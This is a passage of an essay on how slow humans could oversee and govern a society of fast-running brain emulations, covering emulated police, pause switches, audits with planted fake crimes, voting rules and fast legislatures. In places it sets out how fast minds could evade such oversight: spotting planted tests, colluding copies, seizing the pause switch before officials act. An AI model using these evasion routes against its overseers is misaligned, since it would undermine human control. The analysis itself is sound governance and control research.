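A log can show only that nobody has changed an entry since someone wrote it. The entry may have been false from the start, and the police may have left others out. Outsiders can help find such problems, as they have with the certificates that vouch for websites' identities. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that provided these certificates, and issued themselves a false one for Google. Google then promoted public logs of certificates, and in 2015 it used them to discover that a company owned by Symantec had issued one for google.com without permission. The log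 worked because Google had a reason to look for its own name. A police log would need residents who could look up their own cases, and human auditors who checked that the entries matched what had happened to those residents.

Informers could reveal what the police never wrote down. The US False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government up to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Rewards work best against large conspiracies of different people. If each of 500 officers has an independent 1 percent chance of informing, the chance that all stay silent is 0.7 percent. If the 500 are identical copies in the same situation, that chance could be as high as 99 percent. A corrupt commander who held the template could also test an order on private copies, rewording it until none of them showed any wish to report it.

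Money would be a weak reward for reporting misconduct if the officer expected to stop running that evening. A government could instead pay the officer's lineage or let the officer keep running. But the chance to keep running would tempt frightened copies to invent scandals, so the reward would have to depend on evidence from the records. Humans would also need to check that reports were reaching them, for instance by having trusted people send test reports through the same channel.

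### A switch in human hands

Human officials could keep the power to pause every fast mind at once, including both police and residents. Pausing only the police would leave offenders free to act. A general pause also avoids the harm of freezing one suspect while their friends' lives went on. But it would hurt biological people, since hospitals and payment systems might stop working.

The decision to pause could also come too late. If officials talked for ten minutes before acting, police running at *s* = 1,000 would have about a week of their own time to arrest them or cut the line to the switch. The expiring permits that Aguirre proposes for AI chips would work better, because the machines would stop unless officials renewed the permits. The police could still force officials to renew them, so the officials should live in different places, beyond the reach of any fast force.

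Requiring more officials to agree to a pause makes it harder for a hostile faction to order one but easier for it to block one. Suppose there are five officials, and the faction has an independent 10 percent chance of controlling each. If any two can order a pause, the faction has an 8 percent chance of being able to order one itself and a 0.05 percent chance of being able to block a necessary one. If three must agree, both chances are 0.9 percent. If all five must agree, the faction has a 41 percent chance of being able to block a pause. Because a mistaken general pause is fairly easy to undo, two may be the best number, provided that biological services can survive a pause.

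Officials would have to verify that the alarm was real and that the machines had stopped. Regular drills would help with the second check. If the machines paused for an hour every three months, electricity use at the data centres should fall sharply each time, and an engineer could read that from a meter outside the building. Hospitals would also learn from the drills what they could not do without emulations.

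Shulman's discussion of war suggests a limit to all threats of this kind. He imagines a superorganism, a group of copies willing to die for a common aim, that would accept losing 90 percent of its members in a war because it could replace them afterwards. If a police force were organized this way, pausing it might stop it without deterring it. To deter it, humans would have to be able to permanently replace the template from which its members are copied.

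### Whether the regress ends

Economists have shown that a guardian can be checked without appointing a second guardian to watch the first. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman analyses an employer who hires a monitor to catch lazy workers but cannot tell whether the monitor is paying attention. To test the monitor, the employer sometimes secretly asks a worker to slack off, and rewards the monitor only for reporting it.

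Human overseers could test the emulated police by planting fake crimes among their cases, much as governments already test airport screeners. In 2015 American investigators reportedly got fake weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that ordinary supervision had not revealed. If overseers planted 100 fake crimes a day and the police ignored one crime in ten at random, the police would have about a 0.003 percent chance of acting on all 100. Corrupt officers would try to spot the fakes, and at *s* = 1,000 they could study each one for weeks while its human designer slept. They might also ignore only one faction's crimes, so the fakes would have to include crimes by that faction.

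Rahman's arrangement fails if the worker and the monitor collude, which is the problem of the shared cause again. The equipment also has to be checked. In a 1984 lecture, the programmer Ken Thompson described how a compiler, the program that turns written code into working software, could insert a secret entrance that nobody would find by reading the code. David Wheeler later showed how to detect the trick with a second, independently made compiler, but someone still has to trust that the same attacker did not tamper with both.

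So there would probably always be another checker to check, but it matters a great deal who that checker is and what they have to inspect. Humans could not follow a million rulings a day, but they could look after a few templates, the fingerprints of the logs, a register of data centres, some electricity meters and the keys to the switch. All of these change slowly enough for a person to inspect. The people looking after them would be biological, so an ordinary court could still deter them.

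The keepers would also be obvious targets for bribery and threats. The arrangement also depends on some humans understanding the equipment. If emulations came to design the chips, the meters and the tools for inspecting them, a keeper could read every dial correctly and still not know whether the readings were accurate.

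## Could voters and legislatures keep authority over a population that lives faster than they do?

Even honest, well-supervised police enforce whatever laws the legislature passes, so someone still has to control the legislature. In a democracy, voters do that, mostly through elections every few years. No election has included an emulation, so the evidence here comes from political theory, comparison with human legislatures, and arithmetic.

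### What elections do, and how speed weakens it

Elections give officials a reason not to anger voters, and let voters remove those who do. Rulers also learn what is going wrong from the public debate around elections, and voters learn what the rulers have done. The economist Amartya Sen argued that functioning democracies do not suffer famines partly because newspapers report hunger early, and partly because a government that ignored it would lose office. *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 discussion of democracy among emulations on the forum LessWrong, lists another benefit often claimed for elections, that they stop any one group from holding power indefinitely.

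The threat of removal weakens in different ways depending on who is fast. If the officials are human and the residents run at *s* = 1,000, the officials fear the next election as much as they do now, but a resident harmed by a bad law could experience up to 4,000 years before being able to vote against it. If the officials are fast and the voters are human, the voters wait up to four years, but the officials can experience 4,000 years before the next election.

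Debate suffers even over short periods. At *s* = 1,000, emulations live through 2.7 years between one morning's newspaper and the next. A person who read the news for half an hour a day would have about 11 minutes for each year of the emulations' history. By polling day, voters would have to judge a record covering more time than has passed since the founding of Rome. If the polls stayed open for 12 hours, an emulated candidate would live through 500 days before they closed.

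A legislature could shorten the term of office, but no single length would suit both humans and emulations. A term that feels like four years at *s* = 1,000 lasts 35 hours, which is too short for human voters to evaluate the candidates. One alternative is to abolish fixed terms. Schneier on Security's *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) describes a system in which voters assign their votes to representatives as proxies, perhaps one for economic matters and another for health, and can move them at any time. Emulations could then withdraw support within seconds of calendar time, and humans could do so whenever they noticed a problem. But a representative could keep using inattentive humans' proxies for subjective decades, so a proxy should probably expire unless the voter renews it.

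### Whether a faster mind should get more votes

A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should get ten votes, since it would experience a four-year term as forty years and so live with the result for longer. It would also be odd to give ten human-speed copies ten votes but the fast emulation only one, when it uses as much computing and experiences as much time as the ten copies combined.

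Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. The table compares four voting rules in a country with 100 million biological voters and a million emulations, which were copied from 1,000 people and run at *s* = 1,000.

| Voting rule | Emulations' votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per original person | 1,000 | 0.001% |
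| One vote per running copy | 1 million | 1% |
| Votes equal to the square root of speed | 32 million | 24% |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 1 billion | 91% |

One vote per copy would be easy to exploit, though it looks harmless to humans in this table. Hanson expects running costs to stay roughly proportional to speed even far below human speed, so the computing power that runs a thousand emulations at human speed could instead run a million at a thousandth of human speed. Whoever paid for the extra memory would get a million votes instead of a thousand. The square-root rule has the same flaw, since a thousand copies at human speed would have 1,000 votes and one emulation at *s* = 1,000 would have about 32. Only votes in proportion to speed would remove the incentive to split into slower copies.

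The main objection is that speed can be bought. One participant in the discussion wrote that "this approximately means 'more power to rich people'." The original questioner replied that speed would probably not be the cheapest way to buy political influence, since money already buys plenty of it.

The price of a vote would depend heavily on when officials measured speed. Suppose one chip that rents for $2 an hour can run a mind at human speed, which is the more optimistic of the earlier hardware estimates. If votes depended on speed on election day, an extra vote would cost about $48. American campaigns spent roughly $100 per vote cast in 2024 just trying to persuade people. If votes depended on average speed over the previous four years, an extra vote would cost about $70,000. So a long averaging period would answer much of the objection while chips remained expensive. But the price would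 fall as computing got cheaper, and officials would have to monitor every machine for years.

Averaging would not help the biological voters. With 9 percent of the votes, they would lose any election in which fast and slow people wanted different things.

### Who has a right to a say

Political philosophers call the question of who should get a vote the "boundary problem". In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, a collection of papers, Bowman (2022) sets out two common answers. The all-affected principle says that everyone whom a decision relevantly affects should have a say in it, and the all-subjected principle says that everyone subject to a law should have a say in making it. Two contributors, Vuko Andrić and Ludvig Beckman, defend the all-subjected principle, while Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius consider several definitions of who is "subject" to a law and reject them all.

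Both principles would probably give emulations a vote. Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither excludes AI as such, but that an AI would have to be able to act for itself and have interests that matter morally. They are unsure whether any AI ever will. A faithful emulation has a much stronger case because it would have the capacities of the person it reproduces, at least if it is conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently accurate emulation would be.

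Neither principle settles how many votes each person should get. The closest existing debate is about age, where some philosophers argue that young people's votes should count for more because they will live longer under the laws. In Bowman's collection, Axel Gosseries finds the main arguments for this plausible at first sight but thinks they face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. The case for weighting votes by speed takes the same form, but the differences are much larger. A 20-year-old might expect seven times as many remaining years as an 80-year-old, whereas an emulation could have a thousand times as many as a biological person.

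Mogensen rejects the main argument for measuring what a mind has at stake by how long its life feels. His plain-language summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, argues that people have only a vague idea of what felt duration is, and so should distrust their intuitions about its importance. This is a good reason not to treat a thousand subjective years as obviously worth a thousand votes. The argument matters less if the stake is what someone does under a law, such as signing contracts or raising children, because a fast emulation would do more of these things however long they felt.

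Bostrom and Shulman are more worried about copying than speed. They argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of minds. They suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds, to remove the incentive to make them. But they hold that such copies would have the same moral status as anyone else, so this would penalise people for how someone else created them. They also compare limits on the speech of superhuman AI to the campaign finance laws that restrict billionaires. A similar limit would make sense for an emulation that could write a thousand articles while a human opponent wrote one.

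Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested that copies share the original's vote. A hundred copies would then have a hundredth of a vote each, which removes the incentive to make copies for their votes but leaves a large clan with almost no say, however much its members have come to differ. Others suggested that copies wait for a vote, as children do. At *s* = 1,000, 18 subjective years pass in less than a week, so a campaign could still create voters if the copies stayed loyal for those 18 years.

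Goodin offers a reason for fast and slow people to vote separately. He argues that drawing electorates by territory made sense when people mostly affected their neighbors, but makes less sense now that they also affect people far away. Fast emulations would deal mostly with one another, so by his logic they should make most of their own rules. But they would share electricity, chip factories and police with biological people, and both groups would have a claim to a say in decisions about those.

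### Three ways to keep humans above a fast legislature

Governments already let faster bodies make urgent decisions under the authority of slower ones. A fast population could make its laws the same way, with an assembly of emulations setting rules at its own speed while humans kept some authority over the assembly. There are at least three ways to arrange this.

Under a **slow constitution**, humans would write and amend the basic law, the fast assembly would pass everything else, and judges would strike down statutes that broke the constitution. But constitutions go out of date. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), Scheuerman points out that the drafters of a written constitution must foresee conditions for a long and indefinite future, which gets harder as social change accelerates. He argues that fast change also favours less democratic ways of adapting a constitution over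 formal amendment with wide public participation.

Emulation would make this much worse. The fastest amendment to the US Constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18, was ratified in 1971, 100 days after Congress approved it. Emulated minds running at *s* = 1,000 would experience those 100 days as 274 years. Fast judges would reinterpret an outdated clause long before humans could amend it, so the real power over the constitution would pass to those judges.

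The second arrangement is **ratify or lapse**. The assembly's rules would take effect at once but expire unless humans approved them in time. Italy's government can similarly issue a decree with the force of law, which lapses if parliament does not convert it into a statute within 60 days. By the 1990s governments were repeatedly reissuing expired decrees, some for years, until the Constitutional Court banned the practice in 1996. A fast assembly could do the same, so the arrangement would have to forbid it from passing substantially the same law again without human consent.

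In the third arrangement, **emulated representatives** of biological voters would sit in the fast assembly and could block its laws. A district might elect a person and send a new copy of them to the assembly each day. At *s* = 1,000 the copy would serve 2.7 years, then slow to human speed and live among its constituents, who could question it. This would restore something like ordinary accountability, because the copy would go on living at the voters' pace. A year of daily copies from 435 districts would produce about 159,000 retired representatives, but running them all at human speed would take only as much computing as 159 emulations at *s* = 1,000.

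The main practical obstacle is that Hanson expects the first brain scans to destroy the brain. Early on, nobody could stay in the district and also send a copy, so voters would need candidates willing to give up their biological lives. Old scans would be less of a problem than they are for police templates, because a scan made a year ago is only a year behind its human constituents. Fresh copies would still need to catch up on the assembly's business, but a month of subjective reading would take 43 minutes.

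| Arrangement | Earliest point at which humans could end a bad law | As residents at *s* = 1,000 live it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow constitution | 100 days, by the fastest US amendment | 274 years | Fast judges rewrite the constitution by interpretation |
| Ratify or lapse, with weekly sittings | Up to 7 days | Up to 19 years | Humans approve more than they can examine |
| Emulated representatives with a veto | Before the law passes | No wait | Representatives may come to think like their fast colleagues |

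### One week of fast lawmaking

Recent US Congresses have each passed roughly 300 laws in two years, or 150 a year. An emulated assembly at *s* = 1,000 that passed 150 laws per subjective year would pass about 2,875 each calendar week. A human legislature that met for 40 hours a week and reviewed those laws one at a time would have 50 seconds for each.

Legislators could do better by dividing the work. Panels of five would make 87 groups, each with 33 laws a week and over an hour for each law. That is a short time but not absurdly short, particularly if staff and software had summarised the laws beforehand. The main difficulty would be the detailed regulations made under those laws. American agencies issue around 3,000 final rules a year, which would become more than 57,000 a week at *s* = 1,000 and leave the same panels under four minutes for each.

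Many laws would be repealed before any human read them. Suppose each statute had a constant chance of repeal and lasted ten subjective years on average. Of the 2,875 passed in a week, only about 1,280 would still be in force when the human legislature met. If the humans saved time by reviewing only the difference between this week's legal code and last week's, they would never read the other 1,600 laws, which would have governed people and perhaps ruined some of them.

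Reviewers would therefore have to choose which statutes to examine. A sensible constitution might let rules that bind only fast people stand without ratification, but require a vote of approval for any that affect biological people, elections, police templates or the control of hardware. If 2 percent of statutes needed a vote, the whole human chamber would have about 58 a week and could spend 40 minutes on each.

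Someone would then have to decide which laws were internal business, and the fast majority would have a motive to put awkward ones in that category. One safeguard is to let a fifth of the assembly send any law to the humans. That would work when emulations disagreed, but not when they all stood to gain at humans' expense. Emulated representatives of biological voters would protect humans in that case, so the second and third arrangements probably work better together.

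Humans would also need to be able to reject the assembly's laws without causing a disaster. If 2,875 laws lapsed at once, contracts, courts and power supplies might stop working, and legislators who knew this would approve almost anything. If humans rejected the new laws, the last code they ratified should apply, and contracts made in the meantime should remain valid. The assembly could also bundle a disliked rule with several essential ones. Many American states already require each bill to cover a single subject, and a fast assembly would need a strict version of that requirement.

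### Whether speed favours presidents over parliaments

The worry that lawmaking cannot keep up is much older than the idea of emulation. Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), argues that the designers of the separation of powers built the executive to act quickly, and legislatures and courts to deliberate. When society speeds up, more decisions seem to need a quick answer, and power shifts to the executive. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* makes a similar case, and adds that governing parties come to treat parliaments and courts as obstacles.

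The theory of social acceleration fits Italy's decrees and emergencies generally, but it is hard to test. *SLOMODEMO*, a funding proposal by the political scientist van Kersbergen, describes the theory as rich but lacking in causal and empirical precision. Executives have also gained power for other reasons, including wars and the growth of the welfare state.

If the theory is right, a human parliament would have serious difficulty constraining a fast executive. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, partly because leaders could run faster than everyone else. A president at *s* = 1,000 would have 19 subjective years to act during a parliament's one-week recess.

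But the legislature could speed up too, which would let it deliberate at length and still respond quickly to events in the human world. Human governments have to choose between the two, because a debate in which 500 members speak for ten minutes each takes 83 hours, while a president can decide in one. At *s* = 1,000 the debate takes five minutes of calendar time, and an assembly could spend a subjective year on a bill and still pass it in under nine hours. Running 500 legislators at eight times the residents' speed would use only as much computing as 4,000 residents do. A fast population would have to choose only when the danger also moved at fast speed, or when biological people had to take part.

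### The case for a faster government, and the case for a slow one

When a threat develops quickly, a mediocre decision made now may be better than a good one made next year. If emulated engineers could design a dangerous pathogen in an afternoon, a legislature that took two years to ban the equipment would in effect be allowing it until then. Supporters of faster government can point to the 2020 pandemic, when the United States paid companies to manufacture vaccines before regulators had approved them, which got doses to people sooner.

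Speed also lets governments make bad decisions sooner, with fewer people able to object. A fast assembly would avoid part of this problem because it could argue at length. But it could not consult biological people at length, and they are the ones most likely to suffer from its haste.

Humans would also struggle to obey laws written by much faster emulations. Kolt warns that superhuman lawmakers might write rules whose reasoning humans cannot follow, or set standards of care that humans cannot meet. With emulations, even a deadline might be impossible for humans to meet. At *s* = 1,000, thirty subjective days to answer a legal notice would seem generous to the emulations who wrote the rule, but they would pass in 43 minutes of calendar time, and a human could sleep through them. Any law that binds both groups would have to state its deadlines in calendar time and leave humans time to learn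 of it. If such a law took effect after a waiting period of thirty calendar days, the wait would feel like 82 years to the emulations who wrote it.

For laws that apply only among fast people, the argument for slowness is weaker than it looks, because a law that lasts ten subjective years is stable for those who live under it, even if it ends within four calendar days.

### Governing or only consenting

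Britain's monarch must approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. The formal power survives, though using it would cause a crisis. Human ratification of laws passed by a fast assembly could also become a formality, even if nobody planned it, because the assembly would know far more about each law than its human reviewers and refusing would be disruptive.

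Human legislators already approve texts that a machine drafted. Kolt cites a city government in Brazil that used AI to write legislation in 2023. The councillor in Porto Alegre who proposed the law, on water meters, did not tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until after they passed it. The law was harmless. Legislators have long voted for bills written by staff or lobbyists, but they could question those writers at human speed and could have written a rival bill themselves.

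Humans would have more than a power of consent if they could initiate action as well as block it. They could choose the assembly's agenda for part of each week, order it to produce three competing drafts, or demand that it repeal a law. Bostrom and Shulman expect that advanced AI could help citizens assess complicated questions with little effort and check the facts behind a decision. This would help human reviewers greatly if they could trust the adviser, which is difficult when the adviser is also fast.

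Even a working human veto would conflict with the all-subjected principle, because fast emulations could live their whole lives under laws that people outside their society could cancel. Goodin recalls that in nineteenth-century Britain, middle-class men who had just won the vote were in no hurry to extend it to others. Biological voters would have an even stronger motive to keep control, since giving it up might be irreversible. A narrower human veto is easier to defend. Humans have a good claim to decide about their own safety and property and the machines that both groups depend on, but a poor claim to decide how emulations marry or settle debts with one another.
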